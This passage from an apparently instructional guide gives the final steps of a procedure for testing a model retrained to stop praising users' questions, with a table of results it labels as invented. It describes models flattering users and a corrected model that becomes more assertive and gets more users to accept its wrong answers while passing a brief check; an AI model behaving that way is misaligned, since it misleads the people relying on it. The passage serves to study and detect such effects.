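6. Run the paired-response test on the changed model's own answers for any move that has become more common or less informative. Also show some people the original model's complete answers and others the changed model's, and compare how many wrong answers each group accepts, since several small changes can add up.
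7. If quality has fallen, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the original model, the correction was too strong. If none does, the feature was probably doing something useful.
8. Repeat the test with a second starting model before recommending the method to others, because the same correction can succeed with one model and fail with another.

The table shows invented results for a developer who has trained a model to stop praising questions.

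| Measure | Original | Control | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that praise the question | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Answers with assertive phrasing | 87% | 88% | 95% |
| Accuracy on plain questions | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Accuracy when the user is sad and mistaken | 55% | 54% | 46% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45% | 45% | 51% |

The praise has almost disappeared and accuracy on plain questions has barely changed, so the new model would have passed a brief check. But it is more assertive, it is less accurate with upset users who are mistaken, and users are more likely to accept its wrong answers. The control rules out retraining alone as the cause. The developer should keep the original model, add assertive phrasing to the features that the next correction must keep unchanged, and start again at step 1.
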